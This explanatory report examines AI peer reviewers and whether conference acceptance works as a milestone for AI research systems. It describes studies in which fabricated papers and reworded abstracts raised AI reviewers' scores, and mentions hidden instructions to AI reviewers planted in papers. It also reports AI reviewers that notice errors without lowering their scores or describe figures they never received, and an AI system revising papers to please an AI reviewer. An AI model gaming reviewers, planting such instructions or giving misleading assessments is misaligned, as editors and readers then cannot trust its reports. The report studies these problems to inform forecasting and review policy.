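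Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires rating the human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was for spotting technical errors. They rated the AI reviews 0.38 points worse at keeping minor issues in proportion and 0.22 points worse at avoiding technical errors of their own. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which review came from AI, so the ratings may partly reflect people's attitudes to AI.

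Only 13.8 per cent of reviewers and chairs said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6 per cent said it had not. This is the answer most relevant to a milestone. If each paper had two human reviewers whose views changed independently at the 13.8 per cent rate, the AI review would have changed at least one reviewer's view on about a quarter of papers ($1-0.862^2\approx0.26$). The real figure is probably lower, because a persuasive AI review would tend to sway both.

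A stricter test is to have experts judge each criticism separately. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists did this for reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers, according to the project's Carnegie Mellon University page. The same page compares public reviewing tools by precision, the share of their criticisms that hold up. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which gave ScientistTwo's papers their high marks, scored 59.8 per cent, and the research team's own tool scored 95.5. The team built both the benchmark and the winning tool, so the comparison needs an independent repeat, but it is another reason to read the Stanford scores cautiously.

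#### Catching errors

Researchers can test how well a reviewer catches errors by planting known mistakes in papers and counting how many the reviewer finds. The table compares Hamroun's results with those of two November 2026 studies, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) and Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The table's last row comes from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey that describes a trial with human reviewers at a medical journal.

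| Study | What the reviewers read | Worst AI system caught | Best AI system caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamroun | 200 science and medicine articles, one flaw in each | 17.0% | 60.5% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Machine-learning papers, 180 errors in all | 1.7% | 73.3% |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers, 100 errors in all | 30% | 71% |
| Trial with 221 human reviewers | One manuscript with eight weaknesses | – | – (people caught 25% on average) |

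In the human trial, 16 per cent of the reviewers found none of the eight weaknesses. Kim and colleagues cite a worse result from an experiment at a large machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw. The tests used different papers and errors, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, a model that catches 60 per cent of planted errors looks good next to these reviewers, and Hamroun's low rates are disappointing mainly compared with what people hope reviewers do.

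Which system does the reviewing matters more than whether it is AI. The two worst performers on the machine-learning papers were open models that their developers had tuned to review papers in that field. Performance also varies with the type of error. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 80 per cent of planted numerical errors but only 22 per cent of false or misused citations.

Different systems also miss different things. Litvak pooled the findings of every system and caught 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were all omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper instead of adding a mistake. But he did not count false alarms, and a reviewer that objects to everything will catch most errors but be of little use to an editor.

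An AI reviewer may also notice an error without lowering its score to reflect it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each paper so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the scores hardly moved. When two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, each reviewed an unaltered paper twice, their two scores differed by 3.8 to 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the wrong numbers lowered their scores by less than that on average. For the larger Opus, the drop was about one point more than its ordinary variation. A forecaster who sees only the AI reviewer's score may therefore miss a serious fault that the review describes.

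In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers described figures that the researchers had not given them. When the reviewers received the real figures, scores rose slightly and they caught a smaller share of the errors.

#### Scores and decisions

Hamroun's models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews, although every article had already passed review at a leading journal. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems, because journals often ask for major revisions before they accept a paper, and a fresh reviewer can reasonably want more changes.

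The differences between the models are harder to excuse. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 per cent of the articles, and another for all of them. A reviewer that gives every paper the same verdict provides no information about which papers are better, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Other models score papers higher than human reviewers do. In a test by Baumann and colleagues on 60 ICLR papers, a GPT reviewer gave an average of 7.3 and a Claude reviewer 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. AI reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Research Analysis*, an online study of a 2025 conference for AI-written papers, three AI reviewers gave average scores of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale, and their scores differed by at least three points on 49 per cent of the papers. An AI reviewer's raw score therefore means little until someone has measured how that model,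 with the same instructions, scores papers that human referees accepted and rejected.

Once calibrated, a model's scores can be informative. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024 and then tracked which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44 per cent more likely to be published, after allowing for the authors' reputations. Only the scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, not those for originality and significance, and the same was true of the newer GPT-5.

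This fits the FARS study's finding that AI-written papers were weakest on contribution. If AI reviewers can't recognise a lack of originality, they will be most generous where AI-written papers are weakest.

Baumann and colleagues made a similar comparison using 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and at least one fully AI-generated one. They checked how well each kind of score predicted the final decision. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82 per cent of the time, and a higher AI score 71 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may arise because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is steadier than a single score. The area chairs had also read the reviews before deciding, so the test partly measures which reviews they trusted.

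Estimates of how closely AI and human scores agree also vary. The correlation was only 0.15 in the 60-paper test, while *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that AI scores correlate with human scores about as well as human scores correlate with each other. The studies gave reviewers different instructions, and *Review Arcade* found that models given simple instructions were unstable.

Repeat scoring shows how much of an AI reviewer's verdict is luck. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs on only 56.5 per cent of papers, but ten matches in a row is a demanding test. If all papers were alike and each run had a chance $r$ of giving the model's usual score, then $r^{10}=0.565$, which makes $r$ about 0.94. A single repeat would then usually match the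 first score, so the model would agree with itself far more often than two human committees agree with each other.

Consistent AI verdicts can mislead, though, because repeated verdicts from one model amount to a single opinion, and even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an estimate that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was equivalent to only about two independent votes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human ones. If models wrote three of a paper's four reviews, agreement among those three would be much weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

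### How far authors can raise AI scores

A score that authors can raise without improving the research is a poor basis for a milestone. Several teams have measured how much authors can raise AI reviewers' scores this way, but none of them measured the effect on a real conference's decisions.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result in *BadScientist*. They had a program write papers about experiments nobody had run, and gave them to a panel of three OpenAI models to review. They set the panel's pass mark using 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions with known outcomes. The panel accepted up to 82 per cent of the fabricated papers, depending on how the program presented them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score, much as the models in *PaperAnchor* did with wrong numbers. Asking the models to look for fabrication helped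 only slightly.

The 82 per cent shows what could happen if a venue let AI reviewers decide alone, not how many fabricated papers get past human committees. Liu and colleagues point out that it is not an acceptance rate at any conference. The models date from 2025, and no person refereed the papers.

Changes to wording alone have a smaller effect. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues reworded only the abstracts, about 3.5 per cent of each paper's text, of 80 papers that conferences had rejected. AI reviewers' scores rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38 per cent of the papers, and for more than half of those the AI had first marked for rejection. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 1.31 points with one reviewing model and 0.88 with another.

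Those two figures are averages over the successes only. If the other 62 per cent of papers gained nothing, the average rise over all papers would be about $0.38\times1.31=0.50$ points for the first model and 0.33 for the second. These estimates agree well with the average gain of 0.45 points that Baumann and colleagues measured when they had a model rewrite whole papers without changing the science. In *Review Arcade*, automatic rewriting raised the overall score of 36 per cent of papers.

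At a conference where people write most of the reviews, half a point from one AI reviewer makes little difference. Suppose a paper has four reviews, one of them from a model, and rewriting raises that score by 0.45. The paper's average rises by about 0.11. By comparison, ICLR ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.74, and if half of their variance is personal opinion, as it was at NeurIPS in 2014, the luck of the draw moves a four-review average by about

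$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times1.74^2}{4}}\approx0.6$$

The gain from rewriting is about a fifth of that. If all four reviews came from models, the gain would be the full 0.45. Rewriting would also help every time, whereas luck in the choice of reviewers is as likely to hurt as to help.

Scores can also be inflated without intent to deceive, as when ScientistTwo revised its papers to satisfy an AI reviewer. Conferences generally let authors use AI to improve their prose, so no rule forbids this kind of revision.

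### What conferences do about it

The main AI conferences have different rules on AI in reviewing. Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the venues that let reviewers write with AI, while NeurIPS 2025 and FAccT 2025 barred it from the central parts of reviewing. ICML rejects any paper that contains hidden instructions to AI reviewers, though it also hides such instructions in papers to catch reviewers using AI. AAAI's pilot labelled its AI reviews and gave them no scores, so chairs could ignore them and they would not affect a paper's average.

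ICML also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random, so its chairs could compare the scores given under each one. The chairs promised in advance to correct for any systematic difference, but the scores hardly differed. In 2026, NeurIPS ran an experiment in which volunteers reviewed some papers without help, some with a model and little guidance, and some with a model and more structured guidance. The conference supplied the model and logged every exchange, and area chairs rated the reviews without knowing which kind they were reading. Such logs could show what reviewers asked the model to do, which no detector can.

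Earlier, at its 2025 conference, ICLR had tried using AI to comment on reviewers' drafts instead of on the papers. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 per cent revised their reviews. Kim and colleagues add that the new versions were longer and that judges who did not know which were which found them more informative. This use carries less risk for a milestone, because a person still reads the paper and gives the score.

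### Checking a particular acceptance

Where a venue publishes its reviews, as ICLR does, a forecaster can check how much AI reviewers contributed to a paper's acceptance. The first step is to run the reviews through a good detector. A flag on a review is more reliable than a flag on a paper, because AI writes a larger share of reviews. If AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews, only 4 per cent of the flags from the earlier example's detector, which has a 1 per cent false-positive rate, would be wrong, compared with 17 per cent for papers.

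The next step is to recalculate the average score without the flagged reviews. If a paper has scores of 4, 5, 5 and 8, and a model seems to have written the review that gave the 8, removing that review lowers the average from 5.5 to 4.7. At most conferences, that would turn a borderline paper into a likely rejection. The meta-review may help determine whether the flagged review affected the decision, since it often shows which reviews the area chair relied on. If the paper would have been accepted on its human reviews alone, the AI review changes little.

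Someone writing a milestone in advance can reduce the problem further. The criteria can require the developer to request a no-AI reviewing policy where the venue offers one, as ICML did in 2026, although many reviewers there broke it. They can also require the developer to say whether the system revised its papers using feedback from an AI reviewer, and which one. If the venue's reviewers use the same model, the system has in effect already revised the paper using feedback from the model that helps judge it.

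## Rising submission volume and what acceptance still means

An acceptance can lose value even at a conference where every review is honest, because the result also depends on what authors submit. AI tools have made papers much easier to produce.

At the error rates worked out earlier for NeurIPS, a committee accepts 48 per cent of the papers that meet the standard and 17 per cent of the rest. If 30 of 100 submissions meet it, the committee accepts about 14 of those and 12 of the other 70, so 55 per cent of the accepted papers meet the standard. If authors then submit another 100 papers that don't meet it, the committee accepts 17 of them at the same error rates, and the share of accepted papers that meet the standard falls to a third.

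The likelihood ratio for a single pass is still 2.8, because good and weak papers each have the same chance of passing as before. But "as good as the average accepted paper" is now an easier test, so a forecaster who compares AI work with accepted human papers will overrate the AI.

Whether rising volume makes acceptance easier or harder also depends on how many papers the organisers choose to accept. If they kept to the original acceptance rate of 26 per cent, they would need 53 papers instead of 43, and the extra ones would come from further down the list. If they had room for only 26 papers, they would have to be stricter. *Position* (2026), which argues for rewarding reviewers with credits, notes that most machine-learning conferences guarantee accepted authors a chance to present in person, so the size of the venue limits how many papers they can accept. ICML loosened that limit in 2026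 by letting authors publish in the proceedings without attending, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*.

### How fast submissions have grown

Most of the 2024 and 2025 figures below come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). Later figures come from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* for NeurIPS, *Rejoinder* (2026) for ICML and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* for ICLR 2027. Biswas and colleagues give both AAAI figures.

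| Conference | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 | 40,458 in review |
| NeurIPS | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 | – |
| ICML | – | – | 26,600 | – |
| AAAI | – | about 15,000 | over 30,000 | – |

Submission counts are worth comparing only if they were made the same way, because counts for the same conference can differ by thousands. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel gives a figure of around 40,000 submissions for NeurIPS 2026, which may include other tracks or papers that authors registered but never finished.

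AI is not the only cause of the growth. ICLR had roughly 490 submissions in 2017, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), so submissions grew by an average of 47 per cent a year up to 2024. They then grew by 64 per cent a year up to 2026, and the number of papers in review more than doubled for 2027. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* estimates that 2027 has about 14,000 more papers than the earlier trend would have produced, but its data cannot show why authors wrote the extra papers.

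ICLR reported that its 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions and that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper and four per reviewer. The organisers rejected 779 papers without a full decision, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 received a full decision. These three figures add up to 59 more than the number of valid submissions, presumably because ICLR counted some papers twice. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers. It gives its acceptance rate as 27.4 per cent of all valid submissions, but the rate among papers that received a full decision was 39 per cent.

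The number of reviewers is growing more slowly than the number of submissions. ICLR's fact sheets list 18,325 reviewers for 2025 and 21,674 for 2026, a rise of 18 per cent, while submissions rose by 68 per cent. At ACL Rolling Review, submissions rose by 62 per cent between the January and May rounds of 2026, reviewers by 23 per cent and area chairs by less than 1 per cent. Each area chair had about 12 papers in May, up from about 7 in January, according to the figures in ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), though some of the rise may be seasonal.

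During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the review website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, the organisers reset every score to what it had been before authors replied and gave each paper to a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR says the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years.

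### More papers, and polish that proves less

The best evidence that AI tools raise output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covers 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). It excludes core AI research, which was growing for its own reasons.

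To identify authors who used language models, the researchers compared the words in abstracts from before ChatGPT with the words in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, then looked for the GPT-3.5 pattern in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed this pattern, and compared adopters' output before and after adoption with that of similar authors who had not adopted.

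Adopters' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. The gains ranged from 24 per cent for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries to 89 per cent for those with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that the models save the most time for people who write in a second language.

The study doesn't prove that the models caused the increase. It dates adoption by when a paper appears, so it tends to record authors as adopting the models when they are already productive. It also ends before agents that can run experiments became available, so current tools may well have a larger effect.

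Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished writing is still a sign of good research. They measured the prose's complexity by the length of its words and sentences, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

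They conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But they measure quality by reviewers' verdicts, and those reviewers evidently weren't fooled by complex prose alone. Some may have recognised the style and marked it down. Reviewers have still lost a shortcut, since they could once infer something about a paper from good writing before checking its argument. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026) that AI makes articles sound better when "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

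Ma's *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes the effort of producing a plausible paper as a rough filter that kept out much unreliable work. AI has reduced that effort far more than the effort of checking a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on authors' reputations instead. That would give a famous laboratory's AI system an advantage wherever referees can see names, which is another reason for a milestone to require blind review.

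### What five years of ICLR ratings show

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* fits a statistical model to the first-round ratings from each ICLR from 2023 to 2027, then simulates a conference that accepts the top 32 per cent of papers by average score. A paper "belongs" if it would be in the top 32 per cent after very many independent reviews.

The simulated conference accepts as many papers as belong, so the share $s$ of accepted papers that belong is also the chance that a paper that belongs gets in. The likelihood ratio for one pass is therefore

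$$LR=\frac{s}{(1-s)\times 0.32/0.68}$$

| Year | Papers with ratings | Accepted papers that belong | Top-tenth papers rejected | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 13% | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 15% | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 16% | 3.9 |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 17% | 3.8 |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 25% | 3.0 |

In 2023 a pass would have raised a 20 per cent prior to 52 per cent. In 2027 it would raise it to 43.

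Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline up to 2025, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less than they had in 2023. The share of ratings that meant "clear accept" fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent, and more papers scored near the acceptance line, where ordinary differences of opinion decide the result. Either the submissions became more alike or reviewers became more reluctant to give high marks, and the ratings can't show which.

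The sharper drop in 2027 came mainly from two changes in how the conference handled the load. It went from about 3.9 reviews per paper to 3.1, and from a six-level rating scale to a four-level one. Together these changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 points lost that year. Restoring the 2026 number of reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years of researchers' time and recover only about 2.3 points.

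These simulations use early scores, whereas ICLR decides after discussion. Final scores from 2018 to 2025 show no clear trend in how much reviewers disagree. However, reviewers can agree more after discussion without becoming more accurate. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

### A model of authors and reviewers

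In a model that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, authors and reviewers react to each other, unlike in the ICLR simulation.

Each author chooses between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers usually reward, and exploratory research, which pursues a contribution that reviewers may not recognise. Each reviewer chooses between checking a paper's main claims carefully and judging it superficially, by cheap signs of merit such as presentation or an AI reviewer's score. Neither choice requires dishonesty. Let $x$ be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work and $y$ the share of reviews that are superficial. The two payoff equations are

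$$D_A=\alpha+\beta y \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_R=\gamma+\kappa x$$

$D_A$ is how much more an author gains from acceptance-oriented work than from exploration. $\alpha$ is that gain when all reviewing is careful, and combines the differences in cost and in the chance of acceptance. $\beta$ is how much the gain grows as reviewing becomes superficial. $D_R$ is how much more a reviewer gains from superficial judgement than from careful judgement. It rises with $x$ if acceptance-oriented authors add to the workload, because a busier reviewer saves more time by judging superficially. Over time, authors and reviewers move towards whichever choice gains them more.

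Some invented numbers show how this works. Count the value of an acceptance as 1. Careful reviewers accept 50 per cent of exploratory papers and 30 per cent of acceptance-oriented ones, while superficial reviewers accept 30 and 60 per cent. If both kinds of paper cost the same to produce, $\alpha$ is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$. The gap in favour of acceptance-oriented papers is $0.3$ under superficial review, so $\beta$ is $0.3-(-0.2)=0.5$. Authors break even when

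$$-0.2+0.5y=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=0.4$$

Acceptance-oriented work is therefore the better strategy once more than 40 per cent of reviews are superficial. If AI cuts the cost of an acceptance-oriented paper by 0.1, a tenth of the value of an acceptance, $\alpha$ rises to $-0.1$ and the tipping point falls to 20 per cent, even though reviewers have not changed.

Liu and colleagues use $\gamma=-0.2$ and $\kappa=0.4$ for reviewers, so superficial judgement becomes the better strategy once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. The table applies these values to three communities.

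| Acceptance-oriented authors | Superficial reviews | Authors' gain, before AI | Authors' gain, after AI | Reviewers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| 60% | 30% | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 80% | 70% | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.12 |

In the top row, acceptance-oriented work and superficial reviewing are less rewarding than the alternatives, so both disappear. In the bottom row they are more rewarding, so everyone adopts them. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by changing alone. In the bad outcome, an author who explores meets reviewers who don't recognise the work, and a reviewer who checks carefully spends extra effort without changing what authors produce.

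In the middle row, before AI, authors drift towards exploration while reviewers drift towards superficiality, and the result depends on which group changes faster. When AI makes papers easier to produce, authors drift towards acceptance-oriented work instead, and reviewers still drift towards superficiality. If the saving reached 0.2, acceptance-oriented work would be the better choice for authors even under fully careful review, and the good outcome would no longer be stable.

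Producing more papers has a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as many papers as others, the careful outcome was no longer stable. By their formula, submitting 29 per cent more papers is enough to make it unstable. Kusumegi and colleagues found larger increases, but the comparison means little because the model's costs and acceptance rates are invented.

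A forecaster might not notice the change from the acceptance rate. In Liu and colleagues' example, the rate is 65 per cent in both outcomes, but the accepted papers are worth 40 per cent less in the superficial one. The lower value depends on their assumption that an accepted exploratory paper is worth more than an acceptance-oriented one. Under the opposite assumption, the superficial outcome is better for science.

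Nobody has fitted the model to data. It allows only two choices on each side, treats authors and reviewers as separate groups although they are often the same people, and in its basic form has no limit on acceptances. With a limit, Liu and colleagues found that a quarter of authors could keep doing acceptance-oriented work under careful review. The two outcomes also require $\beta$ and $\kappa$ to be positive. Experiments in which rewording raised AI reviewers' scores give some support for a positive $\beta$. There is much less evidence that reviewers judge more superficially as acceptance-oriented work spreads.

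### Remedies

#### Limits on submissions

ICML now treats all of an author's submissions as prior work, so papers on related topics must cite and discuss one another. This makes it harder to split one finding into several papers. Breaking the rule can lead to the rejection of all of the authors' submissions. Agarwal and colleagues announced the rule before the 2026 conference, so their account doesn't include results.

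For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers. It also limited authors new to the major conferences to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no such reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these at the outset and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. The second limit therefore affects a group of papers that is weaker on average, though ICLR says many of them were excellent. ICLR also admits that this limit may tempt qualified reviewers to sell or lend their names.

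The number of papers in review more than doubled despite the limits, though it might have grown even more without them. In simulations for *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, ICLR's rule for new authors saved only about 4 per cent of reviewing hours. A limit of two papers per lead author saved 24 per cent, but kept out about 6 per cent of the best papers. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv has also decided to cap individual submissions.

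Submission limits help forecasters by reducing the number of attempts behind a pass. But ICLR enforces its quotas by rejecting excess papers at random, and those rejections should not count as failures in a milestone. The milestone set out earlier also requires ten papers from one system, so at ICLR at least nine of them would each need a qualified reviewer among the people who sign it.

#### Fees

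A flat fee per paper would raise the cost of both kinds of research equally, so it would affect authors' choice between them only if acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers. If they submit twice as many, as in the example, a fee above a quarter of the value of an acceptance would make the careful outcome stable again. A cash fee that large would exclude many poorer researchers.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires each submission to supply a qualified reviewer or chair from October 2026. Those without one enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity. In May, 38 per cent of submissions came from authors with no available publication record. The policy is too new to have results, but losing the lottery would not indicate anything about a paper's quality.

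#### Audits and rewards

In the model, an audit is a careful assessment that decides whether a paper is accepted, regardless of the ordinary reviews. To restore careful reviewing in a community where all other reviewing is superficial, organisers must audit a fraction of papers greater than $1+\alpha/\beta$. With the invented numbers above, that is 60 per cent before AI makes papers easier to produce and 80 per cent afterwards. No large conference could audit that many, but smaller audits might keep a community that still reviews carefully from sliding into superficial reviewing. Some evidence, described earlier, suggests that audits work better with access to the code and logs.

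Another approach is to reward careful reviewing. With the figures from Liu and colleagues, a reward above 0.2 makes careful reviewing worthwhile for reviewers at any reviewing load. A temporary reward can be enough if it lasts until careful reviewing and exploration support each other. ICML gives free registration to the top 25 per cent of reviewers. This may encourage more effort, but Agarwal and colleagues offer no evidence yet that it does.

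#### Separate tracks and a different kind of review

Raffel proposes separate publication venues for an era of research agents, and at least one conference already exists for AI-generated papers. Separate tracks would reduce the load on human reviewers, but acceptance there would no longer show how AI papers compare with human ones, which is what makes it useful as a milestone. If the main track then excluded AI papers, their failure to get in would reflect only that rule, as it might at the NeurIPS position-paper track.

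*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes that authors rank short summaries of one another's papers in sets of ten, and that only the top-ranked papers receive full reviews. In simulations, this takes a little over half of today's reviewing hours and accepts 95.5 per cent of papers ranked in the top 3 to 10 per cent, compared with 74 per cent now. The simulations assume that an author judges a summary about as well as a reviewer judges a full paper. The ALMA observatory already uses similar rankings to choose among astronomers' proposals, with results that broadly match those of expert panels. But a summary can hide a broken experiment, a common fault in AI-written papers.

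### Comparing passes from different years

These changes can raise or lower an AI system's pass rate even if its papers stay the same. In the ICLR simulations, a system whose papers always ranked in the top tenth would have had 87 per cent accepted in 2023 and 75 per cent in 2027. An influx of weak papers raises the pass rate instead. If it doubles the pool, a paper that used to rank at the edge of the top 32 per cent now ranks at the edge of the top 16. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a rising pass rate means better AI, or even guess whether these changes have raised or lowered the rate.

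The most direct check is to resubmit old papers. In 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. The journals recognized three of the articles and rejected eight of the other nine. These rejections do not show that standards had risen, because the original authors came from prestigious departments and the invented ones did not, and a second set of referees often disagrees with the first.

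A useful check needs to allow for that disagreement. If a new committee accepts about half of the old accepted papers and 15 per cent of the old rejected ones, as the NeurIPS committees did with each other's papers in 2021, the standard has probably held. If it accepts more of both groups, the standard has loosened. With 200 previously accepted papers, the standard error of the first rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx0.035,$$

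or 3.5 points, small enough to detect a ten-point change. At about three reviews per paper and three hours per review, judging those papers again would take roughly one working year. The first round of ICLR 2027 took about 188.

Old papers are hard to use for comparing review standards across years because they lose their novelty and reviewers can find them online. ICLR publishes even rejected submissions with their authors' names. A conference could instead keep a set of unpublished papers and include a few in review each year, much as examination boards reuse questions to compare one year's candidates with another's. These papers would still become less novel over time, so reviewers' scores for soundness would be the safest to compare.

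Using AI to judge the old papers again would be cheaper but unreliable. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from ACL's 2017 conference, which accepted less than 25 per cent of submissions. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds.

Forecasters who can't persuade a conference to run such a test can still compare two AI systems fairly by giving papers from both to the same referees without saying which system or year each came from. The criteria for a milestone that runs over several years should also set a minimum number of human reviews per paper and a range for the acceptance rate, with withdrawn papers counted the same way each time. If the conference falls outside those limits, the arbiters can ask a panel to judge the AI papers alongside accepted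 papers from the year the forecaster wrote the milestone.
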